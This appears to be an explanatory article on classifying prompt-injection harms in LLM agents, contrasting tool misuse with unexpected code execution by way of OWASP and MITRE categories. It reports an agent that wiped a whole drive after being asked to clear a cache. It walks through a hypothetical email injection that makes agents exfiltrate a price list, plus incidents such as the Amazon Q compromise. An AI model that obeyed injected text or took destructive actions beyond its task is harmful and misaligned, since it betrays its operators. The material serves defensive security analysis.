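# Tool misuse and unexpected code execution in LLM agents: how to tell them apart

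## How a tool call turns text into an action

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Some tools run commands or code. Others perform one fixed kind of action, such as sending an email, writing a file or querying a database. A coding assistant that edits files and runs tests is an agent, and so is an office assistant that reads a mailbox and answers routine emails.

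Anyone who can influence what a model writes can also, to some extent, influence what its tools do. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats from a foundation that publishes lists of software risks, has two overlapping categories for the harm that can result. Tool misuse is harmful use of a tool within the permissions the agent already holds, and unexpected code execution is the running of code or commands that the operator did not intend. Choosing between them requires a fairly exact understanding of how the input text leads to the final effect.

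### What the model does and what the harness does

A language model only produces text. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". AWS gives the same account of the models on its Bedrock service. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, holds permissions, checks tool calls and runs them.

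The sequence goes like this. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a schema, which fixes the arguments the tool accepts. A send_email tool might take a recipient, a subject and a body, all plain strings. The model never receives the code behind the tool. When a user sets a task, the harness joins the developer's instructions, the task and any documents that bear on it into one long text, the prompt, and the model writes a continuation. That continuation may contain a tool call, which is a structured request: a tool name with arguments. The harness extracts the call, checks it against the agent's permissions and hands the arguments to the tool's own code. Only now does anything happen outside the conversation, when that code opens a connection to a mail server, say, or writes bytes to a disk. The harness then adds the result to the conversation and the model continues,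 with another call or with a final answer. (For a few tools, web search and code execution among them, Anthropic's own servers do the harness's part.)

So "the agent sent an email" is shorthand. The model wrote a name and three strings, and a perfectly conventional program sent the email.

The parts of that conventional program can fail separately. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a source code audit of agents that run on a user's own machine. It calls the harness a "runtime" and divides it into a prompt builder, a parser, a tool dispatcher, a permission gate and a few other parts. In these local agents, every part runs with the full privileges of the user who started the program, so no internal boundary contains a mistake in any one of them. Some of the mistakes are basic. A model may refuse a dangerous request, but the refusal has no effect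 if the parser strips it out. A permission gate may also run only after the side effect it was meant to prevent.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets separate programs, called MCP servers, supply tools to an agent from the same machine or over a network. The program that hosts the agent still enforces the security policy and asks for the user's consent, so an MCP tool comes at the same point in the sequence as any other tool.

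### One email, two agents

Two hypothetical office assistants at the same company use the same model and harness, and both can read a mailbox and a folder of documents. They differ in one tool. The mail agent has send_email, while the shell agent has run_shell, which passes a line of text to a shell, the program that carries out typed commands. The shell finds the program named in the line, starts it and gives it the rest of the line.

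A user asks each assistant to summarise the unread mail. One message is from a stranger, who asks a routine question about an invoice in the first paragraph. In the second, the stranger tells any assistant that handles the mailbox to send the current price list to an outside address.

Up to this point the second paragraph is data. The mail server stored it, the inbox tool fetched it and the prompt builder pasted it in, and its content did not change what any of them did. Once it reaches the model, its content can affect what happens next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the situation with a database. Programs query databases in SQL, and a programmer can send a query in a form that keeps the user's input separate from the command, so the database engine can never interpret the input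 as an instruction. A language model has no such form, David C explains, because it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks one stretch as instructions and another as material to work on. Attackers exploit this by prompt injection, which means placing text where the model will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction. When the text arrives inside a document or a message, from somebody with no direct access to the system, it is usually called indirect prompt injection.

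Suppose the injection works on both agents. The mail agent's model emits a call to send_email, with the outside address as recipient and the price list as body. The shell agent's model emits a call to run_shell, whose only argument is a command line that starts a mail program and gives it the same file and address. The harness checks both calls and lets them through because each names a tool that the agent may use and has arguments in the right format.

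The send_email code then copies its strings into the fields of a message and passes the message to a mail server. Even if the body contained a valid shell script, the recipient would receive it as text. The run_shell code instead passes its string to the shell, which parses it as a program and runs it.

Here, an interpreter is any component that treats its input as a program. Examples include shells, language runtimes such as Python's, template engines, which fill in documents and may evaluate expressions in them, and unsafe deserialisers, which rebuild stored objects and can run code in the process. The table shows how each component handles the stranger's paragraph and the text the model derives from it.

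| Component | Mail agent | Shell agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server and inbox tool | data | data |
| Prompt builder | data | data |
| Model | instruction | instruction |
| Permission gate | data (a tool name and arguments to check) | data (a tool name and arguments to check) |
| The tool's own code | data (the fields of a message) | data (one string to pass on) |
| Shell | not involved | program |

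Code ran in both cases, because send_email is code too. The difference is that in the shell agent, an interpreter ran attacker-influenced text as a program.

The stranger did not need to type any commands, because the model composed the command line from the email, which was in English. This gives the attacker less exact control than typing at a keyboard would, but the difference offers little protection. Microsoft (2026) advises developers to treat any tool parameter that the model can influence as attacker-controlled input.

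The older literature on injection mostly concerns attacks in which the attacker has to break out of a slot meant for data. MITRE's *CWE-74* is the general entry for injection in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software mistakes. One of its examples is a web page that lists a user's home directory by adding the user's name to a fixed command. A name that contains a semicolon ends that command and begins another, because a Unix shell treats the semicolon as a separator. An attacker doesn't need this step with run_shell, because its whole argument is already a command.

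### What the trick leaves open

"The attacker tricked the model" is true of both incidents. The email, the model and the model's error are identical in each, so a label based only on these must put both incidents in the same category.

MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the catalogue's entry for prompt injection, calls the consequences "entirely contextual". It lists consequences ranging from a model printing a slur to remote code execution, where the model's output feeds a code interpreter. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a listing in a public vulnerability database, includes an August 2026 record about running commands through a shell tool. It also includes a February 2025 record in which an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue from the development platform GitLab. Counting entries under CWE-1427 would therefore show how often attackers can get at models through prompts, but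 not how often that leads to running commands.

Microsoft goes further and says that the model isn't the issue at all, because it turns language into tool calls as designed. In its view, the vulnerability lies in how frameworks and tools trust the result. This is debatable, since a model that ignored the stranger's second paragraph would have prevented both leaks, and researchers are trying to train models to ignore such text. David C doubts that they will ever fully succeed, and calls language models inherently confusable deputies. A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. This disagreement hardly affects the choice of label, because a better model would protect both the mail agent and the shell agent.

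Under a simple design rule that David C credits to a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model's privileges drop to those of a party while it processes that party's information. An agent that had just opened a stranger's email would lose both send_email and run_shell. The rule is good, but it doesn't help distinguish tool misuse from unexpected code execution either.

### Entry point, weakness, path, consequence

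Much of the confusion in classification comes from asking one word to do four jobs.

The entry point is where the attacker's text gets in, which for both agents is a prompt injection in an email. The path is the series of components and tools that the text's influence then passes through. The mail agent's path ends at a mail server, while the shell agent's path goes through a shell. The consequence is the harm, which here is that an unauthorized person gets a price list. The weakness is the fault that somebody could fix.

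The entry point, the path and the consequence can vary independently. If the stranger's paragraph is on a web page that the assistant visits, only the entry point changes. The two agents reach the same consequence by different paths. Running the shell agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach, can remove the consequence without changing the path. Microsoft describes a sandbox that gives the code its own filesystem in the cloud, away from the machine where the agent process runs. If the sandbox has neither the price list nor a network connection, the stranger gets nothing, but the shell has still run a command that the operator never intended.

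Vulnerability records already make a version of this split. *Key Details Phrasing*, a guide from the CVE Program, which runs the public register of individual vulnerabilities, gives a template sentence with separate slots for the flaw type or root cause, the component, the attacker, the impact and the vector. It defines a vector as the inputs or processes that an exploit requires, which for an agent covers both the entry point and a good part of the path. In older software the distance between them was often short. In an agent, a model and then perhaps several tools come in between, so it helps to record the two separately. Working from code, Zhang and colleagues similarly split tampering into two categories, one for untrusted text that enters the prompt and one for untrusted data that steers a tool, because different components are at fault and an auditor who writes rules for one would miss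 the other.

The weakness is the hardest of the four to identify. The mail agent's code has no bug, since send_email did what it was written to do. The fault is in a design decision about the harness, which let an agent that had just read a stranger's message send email, without asking anyone, to an address that nobody at the company had chosen. The shell agent has the same gap, and its tool also accepts any command. Zhang and colleagues ask three questions at each boundary in the system: what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands between them. They designed these questions to find coding faults and exclude failures that depend on the model's judgement. But answering the third question also locates the weakness here, in the permission gate.

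However, MITRE also lists prompt injection among the weaknesses. CWE-1427 describes a product that builds its prompts in a way that keeps the model from telling user input from the developer's directives. But MITRE calls "prompt injection" an attack-oriented term for changes to a prompt, whether they come from this weakness or another, and warns that the root cause may lie elsewhere if the text came from a third party that the product should not have trusted. And if David C is right that no current model enforces the boundary, every agent that takes in outside text has this weakness to some degree, so it can't explain why one agent leaks data through its mail tool and another runs commands.

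MITRE's better examples record a chain of weaknesses. In one, a library that turned questions into database queries and charts was open to prompt injection (CWE-1427), which let an attacker run arbitrary Python code (CWE-94, code injection) where only chart-drawing code was supposed to run. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) does not treat attack names as mutually exclusive, because a single attack can involve several steps that each have their own name. For example, an attack can arrive in a poisoned document, hide behind odd Unicode characters, expose the system prompt and end by calling a tool that has too many privileges.

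The August 2026 record in GCVE describes a prompt injection that bypasses the consent gate of a shell tool in the Strands Agents Tools package. The injection is the entry point, the shell tool is on the attack path, and a fix would go in the gate, which was supposed to wait for a person's approval. The record's title mentions all three, but its catalogue number, CWE-1427, covers only the injection.

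## What OWASP's two categories say and where their examples cross

CWE-1427 describes how an attacker's text gains influence over the model. OWASP's two categories describe what happens after that, and OWASP has defined each of them twice. In its threat taxonomy *Agentic AI*, now at version 1.1, they are T2, Tool Misuse, and T11, Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks. (RCE, or remote code execution, means an attacker running code on somebody else's machine.) In the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a shorter list of the most critical risks published on December 9 (OWASP, 2025), they are ASI02 and ASI05.

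The two documents ought to agree. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list, describes version 1.1 of the taxonomy as a minor update that synchronises it with the list. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who wrote the post, all had leading roles in the project.

### The definitions

In T2, attackers use deceptive prompts or commands to make an agent abuse its tools while "operating within authorized permissions". OWASP contrasts this with a traditional exploit. Every step can look legitimate, and the harm comes from how the agent chains the steps or fills in the arguments. In one scenario, the agent is allowed to use a booking tool and the tool works correctly, but an attacker manipulates the function call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one.

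The clause about permissions separates T2 from T3, Privilege Compromise, in which an attacker exploits badly managed permissions to perform unauthorized actions. It doesn't separate T2 from T11, because an agent with a shell tool has permission to run commands, including malicious ones.

OWASP defines T11 less precisely. In the short definition in its threat table, attackers exploit "AI-generated execution environments" (presumably environments that run AI-generated code) to inject malicious code, run unauthorized scripts or "trigger unintended system behaviors", which could cover almost anything. A longer description elsewhere in the document starts with code execution, then adds that attackers can manipulate agents into running unauthorized commands, exfiltrating data or bypassing security controls. But an agent can exfiltrate data without running any code, as the mail agent did with the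 price list.

The Top 10 widens the definition of tool misuse in a different direction. Microsoft summarises ASI02 as the misuse of legitimate tools through unsafe chaining, ambiguous instructions or manipulated tool outputs, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* adds excessive privileges to the causes. Unlike T2, ASI02 apparently doesn't require an attacker, since an honest user can give an ambiguous instruction.

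Adversa AI's vendor guide, *OWASP ASI02*, opens with an accident of this kind. In December 2025, a developer asked Google's AI coding assistant to clear a project's cache, and the agent deleted the whole D: drive. Adversa AI stresses that no attacker was involved and that the agent had misread a routine request. It also says the agent deleted the drive by executing a command with the permissions it had, so the guide's opening example of tool misuse would fit unexpected code execution just as well.

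Velida, a developer, gives the fullest account of ASI05 in *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents*, where he works through the entry for his own agent. He describes it as covering unexpected or adversarial code execution that leads to host or container compromise, persistence (the attacker keeps a foothold after the first break-in) or sandbox escape. A container is a packaged environment that keeps a program partly separate from the rest of the machine. In his paraphrase, these outcomes need "host and runtime-specific mitigations beyond ordinary tool-use controls".

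His account also lists tool misuse, along with prompt injection and unsafe serialization, as a way that text can become unintended executable behaviour. Tool misuse can therefore be a cause of unexpected code execution as well as an alternative classification. This seems to mean that misuse belongs under ASI05 if it ends in unintended code running, and under ASI02 otherwise. That is the closest thing to a rule for separating the two entries, but it is inferred from a paraphrase, so it shouldn't settle disputes over exact wording.

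Even if one accepts the rule, it can be read in more than one way. When the shell agent mailed out the price list, a shell ran a command that the operator never intended. If that is enough, the incident is ASI05. But the command only sent one file. It left nothing behind on the machine and didn't escape from anything, so a strict reader of the list of outcomes could say that no host was compromised and put the incident back in ASI02 with the mail agent. TechRepublic's summary of ASI05 allows a third reading, because it describes unsafe code or commands that run "without proper isolation or review". On that wording, the same command might not count as ASI05 if it ran inside a well-built sandbox.

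The reading based on whether code ran is better because an investigator can often establish from logs that a shell received a command, whereas "compromise" comes in degrees. The clause about mitigations also supports this reading. Once a shell runs text that an attacker influenced, the damage depends on what the machine allows that command to reach, even if this attacker only wanted a price list.

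### Scenarios that cross the line

OWASP's scenarios don't follow the rule consistently. In the sixth scenario under T2, an attacker uses prompt injection to change an agent's goal, so that the agent misuses a shell tool and executes a malicious command. This is almost exactly the shell agent example, and it also matches the part of T11 about running unauthorized commands. OWASP presumably filed it under T2 because the agent had permission to use the shell.

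The third scenario under T11 has the opposite problem. An attacker exploits the ambiguity of natural language to craft commands that make an email agent exfiltrate sensitive messages over POP3, a protocol for fetching mail from a server. OWASP may have put this scenario in a category about code because of the word "commands", but these appear to be ordinary-language commands to the agent, and a POP3 server sends messages without running anything in them. The category would fit if the agent wrote a script to talk to the mail server, but OWASP doesn't mention one. The other two T11 scenarios do involve generated code. In one, an agent writes infrastructure scripts with hidden commands in them, and in the other, a workflow system runs AI-generated scripts that contain backdoors.

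Harmful email turns up all over the taxonomy.

| OWASP threat | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| T2, Tool Misuse | A customer service agent extracts customer records and sends them out through an automated email system |
| T6, Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation | A chatbot drops its instructions and chains tools to exfiltrate data or send unauthorized emails |
| T9, Identity Spoofing and Impersonation | An agent that may send email sends malicious messages in a legitimate user's name |
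| T11, Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks | An email agent leaks sensitive messages over POP3 |

The mail agent with the price list would fit T2, T6 or T9 about equally well. T2 describes the tool that sent the message, T6 describes what the attacker did to the agent's goal, and T9 describes whose name was on the message. All three can be true of one email, so anyone who picks just one for an incident report is choosing which fact to put first.

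OWASP also provides a decision path of six questions that a team can ask about its agent. The third question is whether the agent carries out actions using tools, system commands or external integrations. A yes brings in six threats at once: tool misuse, privilege compromise, resource overload, unexpected code execution, abuse of the protocols between agents, and supply chain attacks. Every agent with a tool gets a yes, including one whose only tool is send_email. The question is about a system's design, so it works reasonably well for a team deciding what to worry about before launch, but it can't help someone choose between two labels for an incident.

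The countermeasures are a little more informative. For T2, OWASP's threat table lists access checks, rate limits and monitoring of the agent's tool use. For T11, it lists restrictions on code generation, sandboxed execution and manual review of generated code that has elevated privileges. This fits Velida's paraphrase that ASI05 needs host and runtime controls. But the playbook for step 3 combines the measures for all these threats, and it recommends execution sandboxes specifically to stop tool misuse from affecting production systems. It also suggests resetting or destroying the sandbox after each tool run. So a need for runtime controls is only weak evidence that an incident belongs under ASI05.

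### The Amazon Q extension

The Amazon Q compromise shows how much the use of the labels can vary. Amazon Q is Amazon's coding agent, which developers can install as an extension to VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. In July 2025 an attacker got a prompt into the extension's public code repository that instructed the agent to wipe the system "to a near-factory state". Amazon published the altered code as version 1.84.0 without noticing, and OWASP writes that the update affected thousands of developers before anyone caught it. The prompt did not execute as intended. The public vulnerability register lists the compromise as CVE-2025-8217.

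OWASP's taxonomy classifies this incident as a supply chain attack. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put it under ASI02, as their example of agents that "bent legitimate tools into destructive outputs". The Top 10 also has a supply chain entry, ASI04, but they illustrate it with a different incident. The two OWASP publications differ on this even though they appeared together, after an effort to synchronise them.

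Both choices are understandable. The supply chain label describes how the prompt got in, through a trusted update and before any user input. The tool misuse label describes the prompt's instruction, which was for an agent to use its ordinary access to a developer's machine against the developer. A code execution label could also fit, because an agent would quite possibly wipe a system by running commands. The taxonomy's definition of a supply chain compromise already covers all of these outcomes, since it includes compromised components that let an attacker manipulate the agent's actions, obtain data or run arbitrary code.

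Of the two labels that OWASP uses, supply chain fits better, because the repository was compromised and version 1.84.0 was released, but the destruction never happened. Sotiropoulos and colleagues therefore describe as completed a misuse that OWASP's own taxonomy records as a failed attempt. Tool misuse is a fair name for what the attacker wanted, but an incident list that mixes what attackers wanted with what they achieved will give odd totals.

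PointGuard AI's glossary entry *OWASP ASI05* lists "the Amazon Q DNS-exfiltration injection" among the incidents that fit unexpected code execution. This is probably a different incident from the July one, though both involve Amazon Q, so the entry probably doesn't put the July incident in a third category. DNS translates domain names into network addresses, and attackers can smuggle data out through it by putting the data into the name that a machine looks up. The July prompt was meant to destroy data, and OWASP's account of it includes neither exfiltration nor DNS.

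The DNS flaw still raises the same classification problem. If an injected prompt makes an agent run a command that looks up a domain name containing a password, the harm is a leak, but the boundary rule would put the incident under ASI05 because the agent ran an unintended command. If the agent instead has a dedicated lookup tool that accepts only a domain name, the same password can leak by the same route, and the incident is tool misuse. The term "DNS exfiltration" fits both cases because it describes the route and the result but not the tool.

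(The Replit database deletion, another well-known case, really does collect three labels: supply chain in the taxonomy, rogue agents in the launch post and code execution in PointGuard AI's glossary.)

### The list for language model applications

Before OWASP wrote anything specific to agents, its Top 10 for LLM Applications included two entries that correspond roughly to tool misuse and unexpected code execution. Excessive Agency is the risk that an application gives a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. Improper Output Handling is the risk that software passes a model's output to another component without checking it.

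OWASP writes in its taxonomy that Excessive Agency partly covers T2, but it gives T2 its own entry because agents keep memory beyond a single session, rely more on tools and can delegate work to other agents. It relates T11 to Prompt Injection and output handling, and argues that an attacker can directly manipulate an agent that has tools into running commands. The link to output handling continues in the Top 10 for agents. Velida reports that ASI05 there builds on the mitigations for Improper Output Handling.

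This correspondence is helpful but not one-to-one. Excessive Agency and Improper Output Handling are weaknesses, while T2 and T11 describe attacks, and knowing the weakness isn't enough to determine the attack label, or the reverse. One system can easily have both weaknesses, as the shell agent does. It has excessive agency because an assistant that summarises mail doesn't need a shell, and improper output handling because the harness passed the model's string to that shell without checking what it would do. The mail agent shows mostly excessive agency, since it could write to any address without approval, but the lack of any code to check the recipient the model had chosen could also count as improper output handling.

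The numbering can also cause confusion, because OWASP has since released a 2026 edition of the list that renumbers some entries. Excessive Agency was LLM06 in the 2025 edition and is now LLM03, which was Supply Chain in 2025. The taxonomy for agents cites the 2025 numbers throughout. An undated "LLM03" on a report about the Amazon Q compromise could therefore mean either Supply Chain or Excessive Agency, since both plausibly apply.

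### A checklist or a tally

Whether this overlap is a fault depends on what the categories are for. OWASP presents the Top 10 as practical guidance and a starting point for people who build and defend agents, who go through the list checking whether each entry could happen to their system. A checklist used this way should err on the side of repetition, because reading two entries that both lead to sandboxing the shell takes only a few extra minutes, while a gap between entries could leave the shell unsandboxed and the machine compromised.

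Velida's project is a good example of the benefit. His agent answers questions about his own health data using twelve read-only tools, with no shell or code interpreter, so under a strict scheme he would have skipped ASI05. He went through it anyway because his agent still runs inside a container and passes arguments written by a model to real programs. Under that heading he describes checks that reject any date argument that isn't a date, a container that runs without administrator rights, and automatic scans for known vulnerabilities. He also noticed that the container's network access could be tighter. Some of what he lists, such as a 365-day cap on query ranges, has little to do with code execution, but including it in a checklist does no harm.

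Inconsistent labels would distort a count of incidents. To find out whether tool misuse is growing faster than code execution, a researcher needs to give each incident a label that a second researcher would also choose. But the Amazon Q compromise counts as tool misuse under one OWASP document and as a supply chain attack under another. Allowing several labels per incident helps somewhat, because no fact gets lost, but the broadest category then tends to get the highest count. Tool misuse is very broad, because almost any attack that works through an agent's tools stays within the agent's permissions, including every attack through a shell that the agent was allowed to use.

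Sotiropoulos and colleagues promise "a shared language", with mappings to OWASP's other lists and to a scoring standard for AI vulnerabilities. A shared language requires that two people who look at the same event usually use the same word for it. It is fair to hold the categories to that requirement too, even though OWASP did not, for the most part, promise a scheme for counting.

The overlap in the list can stay if people who file incidents adopt an order of priority. The wording of ASI05 suggests that an incident belongs there if unintended code ran, even when tool misuse was the cause. But an incident description needs enough detail to apply that rule. OWASP's POP3 scenario doesn't identify the tool that fetched the mail, and its Amazon Q entry doesn't identify the tool that would have wiped the disk.

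## Tests for choosing the label

An order of priority only helps if people can agree on whether unintended code ran. An investigator can decide this in at least five ways, by looking at the type of tool, the outcome, the root cause, what the operator expected the tool to do, or the repair that would have prevented the harm. Most of these tests easily separate the mail agent from the shell agent, but they give conflicting results in less clear cases. Knowing why the boundary exists makes it easier to choose a test in those cases.

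### What an attacker can reach

Hold everything about an agent fixed except the text that an attacker controls. Let X be every text that the attacker can get to a tool t, and let E(t, x) be what happens when the tool receives the text x. The set of effects that the attacker can reach is then

R(t) = {E(t, x) : x in X}.

For send_email, x consists of a recipient, a subject and a body. R is infinite because there are infinitely many possible bodies, but every member of R is an email, which a developer can confirm by reading the tool's code. If the developer adds a check that rejects addresses outside the company, R shrinks to internal emails, and they can confirm that the same way.

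For run_shell, the tool's code doesn't usefully limit R. The text can name any program on the machine or contain a new one, so R includes everything the process has the privileges to do, such as reading and changing the user's files, opening network connections and installing software. A sandbox around the shell makes R smaller, but somebody has to examine the user account, the operating system and the sandbox to find out how small.

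The two categories are separate because they differ in what limits the damage, and so in what a reviewer has to inspect. This difference also explains why the two agents get different labels even though both leaked the same price list. Either agent could be made to leak the list, but a stranger who got the shell agent to start a mail program could have got it to start something else by wording the email differently.

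Attackers don't fully control x, because the model composes the tool call. But they can reword and try again, so it is sensible to assume they can reach all of R. The size of R doesn't measure severity, since a mail tool with access to the payroll can do more harm than a shell in an empty sandbox with no network.

### Tool type and outcome

The simplest test is based on the tool's stated purpose. If an attacker abuses a tool meant to run commands or code, the label is unexpected code execution, and if the attacker abuses any other tool, it is tool misuse. A team can apply this test to a list of tools before anything has gone wrong.

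Choosing the label by whether the tool is a shell fails in both directions. Suppose a shell tool accepts only three fixed commands with no arguments. An attacker can only choose among those three, so triggering one at a bad moment is ordinary tool misuse, even though the tool is a shell.

The opposite failure is more serious. MITRE's *CWE-88* describes a 2016 vulnerability in PHPMailer, a PHP library for sending email. PHPMailer passed the sender's address to PHP's mail function among the options for the program that sends the mail. It checked that the address was valid, but valid addresses can contain spaces, so an attacker could write one that the mail program would read as extra options, including one that named a program to execute. If an agent's send_email tool had this flaw, the tool-type test would classify every attack on it as tool misuse, whatever the attacker ran.

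The outcome test handles both cases, because it depends on whether attacker-influenced code ran. It is also closest to the wording of ASI05, but "attacker-influenced" needs a definite meaning. Suppose a user asks an agent to add up the invoices in a mailbox, and the model writes a short Python script that contains the amounts. A stranger's invoice for 400 euros has then influenced code that ran, but that alone isn't an attack. A stranger who can change only a number in the script can change only the total, while one who can get the model to add a line can do anything that Python can do on that machine. So the test should depend on whether the attacker could choose what the code does, not on whether some of the attacker's text ended up in it.

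Code execution alone doesn't identify the fault. MITRE's *CWE-94*, the entry for code injection, warns that people frequently apply it to anything that ends in code execution. That impact "does not by itself indicate a root cause weakness", because dozens of weaknesses can lead to it.

### The root cause in MITRE's catalogue

The root-cause test goes by the component that failed, and the CWE catalogue provides the vocabulary.

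MITRE's *CWE-78* covers products that build an operating-system command from outside input and fail to neutralise the parts of the input that change the command. In one variant, the programmer intends to run a fixed program with the input as its argument. For example, a network tool might run nslookup, which looks up domain names, on a hostname the user supplies. If the hostname contains a command separator, the attacker's program can run after nslookup finishes. In the other variant, the input selects the entire command, and the product passes it to the operating system.

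MITRE treats the variants as distinct programmer errors. In one, a programmer who runs nslookup on a user's hostname expects untrusted input but handles it badly. In the other, the programmer passes on whole commands and never intended an untrusted party to supply them, but probably overlooked another way for attackers to provide input.

An agent's run_shell tool closely resembles the whole-command variant of CWE-78. The developer wanted the model to write commands for the user and overlooked that a stranger's email could also supply them. The match is imperfect because the definition of CWE-78 is about neutralising special elements. A shell tool's whole input is supposed to be a command, so there is nothing to neutralise, and escaping the special characters would break the tool.

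CWE-88 covers argument injection, in which the program stays fixed and the attacker adds options to it. MITRE gives the example of a script that runs ls, the Unix command for listing files, on a filename from the user. The script accepts only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, which rules out command separators. But ls treats a name that begins with a hyphen as an option, so an attacker can list the directory and everything below it. No attacker code runs in this example, but the same weakness in PHPMailer let an attacker execute a program. CWE-88 can therefore fit either label, depending on the fixed program's options.

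CWE-94 applies only when a product intentionally constructs code. One of MITRE's examples is a script that adds up numbers by passing the user's list to Python's eval function, which evaluates its input as Python code. If a user types code instead of numbers, the script executes it, and that code can do anything the process can do. The fix is to split the list and convert each item to an integer, so that the script can only produce a sum or an error message.

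CWE-1427, prompt injection, applies equally to the mail agent and the shell agent, so it can't determine which label to use. MITRE classes it as a special case of command injection and lets analysts assign it to real vulnerabilities, provided the fault is in how the product builds the prompt. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a 2026 GitLab flaw that let a user insert text into an AI agent's instructions and potentially cause unintended commands to run under other users' names. GitLab filed it under CWE-1427. Under the outcome test, it would probably count as unexpected code execution, although "command" might also mean an ordinary action inside GitLab. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a similar listing from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, has only 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, and one of them merely lets users read an assistant's hidden system prompt.

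MITRE discourages the use of *CWE-1426*, which covers products that fail to validate a generative model's output, even though it seems to fit agent flaws. It tells analysts to look for the root cause instead. For most prompt injection, MITRE suggests *CWE-77*, the broad entry for command injection. It suggests considering CWE-78 if the result is an operating-system command, and CWE-94 if the model's output goes directly into a component that parses and executes code.

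| Entry | Fault | MITRE's advice on using it |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-77, command injection | Outside input alters a command of any kind | Allowed in limited situations, with careful review |
| CWE-78, OS command injection | Outside input alters or supplies an operating-system command | Allowed |
| CWE-88, argument injection | Outside input adds options to a fixed command | Allowed, without forcing a fit |
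| CWE-94, code injection | Outside input alters code that the product constructs | Allowed in limited situations, with careful review |
| CWE-1426, unvalidated model output | The product relies on a model's output without enough checks | Discouraged |
| CWE-1427, prompt injection | The prompt mixes outside input with the developer's directives | Allowed if the fault is in building the prompt |

This advice isn't entirely consistent. An analyst who starts from CWE-1426 will label the shell agent CWE-78 or perhaps CWE-94, while one who starts from the prompt will choose CWE-1427. The suggestion to use CWE-77 for most prompt injection is probably outdated, because MITRE published CWE-1426 in July 2024, four months before CWE-1427 existed. But even with consistent advice, choosing a label would be difficult because the incident involves several weaknesses.

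MITRE acknowledges that it is still difficult to distinguish common attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses. It says so in a note to *General Software Weaknesses*, a category added in April 2026 for ordinary weaknesses that often appear in AI products. The category includes OS command injection, code injection, path traversal and missing authorization, but MITRE prohibits analysts from using the category itself as a label. The mail agent's fault is probably closest to missing authorization (CWE-862), because no component checked whether anyone entitled to release the price list had asked for it.

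Sorting attacks by where they enter has a similar problem, because the resulting categories don't match the distinction between tool misuse and code execution. In *Bridging AI and Software Security*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) identify seven points of attack in an agent's workflow, from the system prompt to the final response, and divide attacks into those on the model and those on traditional software. In one example, an attacker tampers with a bank transfer's parameters to raise the amount from 500 to 50,000. Gasmi and colleagues count this as JSON injection, a traditional software attack, but the bank's tool only transfers money. Their scheme is reasonable for the purpose they used it for, which was testing defences at each point.

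### An audit of one agent's advisories

Zhang and colleagues apply a root-cause test on a much larger scale in their source code audit. They ask three questions about each boundary, covering the untrusted input, the privileged operation and the component between them. The answers lead to five categories: prompt handling, tool and skill execution (a skill is an add-on that a user can install), permission and isolation, network communication, and authorization. An auditor goes through the categories in that order and assigns the first one that matches the missing check.

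The definition of tool and skill execution includes both path traversal and command injection. In path traversal (CWE-22), an attacker supplies a file path that leads outside the folder a tool should stay in. Grouping the two makes sense because in both cases a crafted argument escapes the intended operation and the tool dispatcher should have stopped it. But path traversal in a read-only tool exposes the contents of other files, while command injection lets the attacker do anything the process can do. The category therefore includes both tool misuse and unexpected code execution.

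Zhang and colleagues classify path traversal inconsistently. They list its detection rules under permission and isolation, which follows from their procedure of checking whether file operations stay inside the permitted path. Path traversal therefore belongs to one category by the component at fault and to another by the operation it reaches.

The order of the categories also matters. Zhang and colleagues designed their procedure to classify weaknesses in an agent's code, and used it on published security advisories and their own detection rules. Applied to the price-list incident, it would probably stop at prompt handling for both agents, because the stranger's text reached the model as if it were a trusted instruction. Anyone who wants to know what the attacker could reach has to start with the last category.

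The advisories all come from OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own machine. Zhang and colleagues collected 602 that the project had published between January 31 and May 15, 2026. They dropped 130 because they could not recover the code change that fixed the problem, and 26 because there was no JavaScript or TypeScript to scan. Of the remaining 446, 77 were labeled authorization bypass (CWE-863), 31 path traversal and 30 OS command injection. These figures don't show whether tool misuse was more common than code execution under OWASP's labels, because an authorization bypass can give a stranger access to a shell as well as to a calendar.

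The researchers wrote detection rules based on the 229 advisories published before April 1 and tested them on the 217 later ones. With the rules, the scanner Semgrep detected 66.8% of the later advisories, up from 21.7%, and another scanner, CodeQL, detected 75.1%, up from 13.8%. These rates are generous because any alert in a file that the fix changed counted as a detection. When a reviewer checked 50 alerts from OpenClaw's current code, only six matched the fault the rule was meant to find.

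CodeQL with the new rules found 90% of the command injection advisories in the earlier group but only 60% in the later one, where two of the rules were too narrow to match the forms the faulty code took. The later group had just ten such advisories, so the 60% figure is rough.

The rules also missed many incomplete denylists, which are lists of forbidden inputs with something missing. Semgrep found 37.5% of these and CodeQL found 50%. Code with an incomplete denylist looks correct to anyone who doesn't know what the list was meant to forbid. Applying a root-cause test to an agent's tools also requires this kind of knowledge, which usually has to come from the operator.

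### What the operator agreed to

Under the expectation test, the label depends on whether running the content was part of the tool's agreed job. For example, an agent that marks programming homework has to run students' code. If a student submits a program that ties up the marking machine for an hour, the result is harmful, but the code execution was expected.

This test depends on how broadly we read the agreement. The operator of the shell agent agreed that it could run commands. If that agreement covers every command, none can be unexpected, and the label "unexpected code execution" never applies to shell tools. On a narrower reading, the test gives the same answers as the outcome test, because nobody agrees to run an attacker's command.

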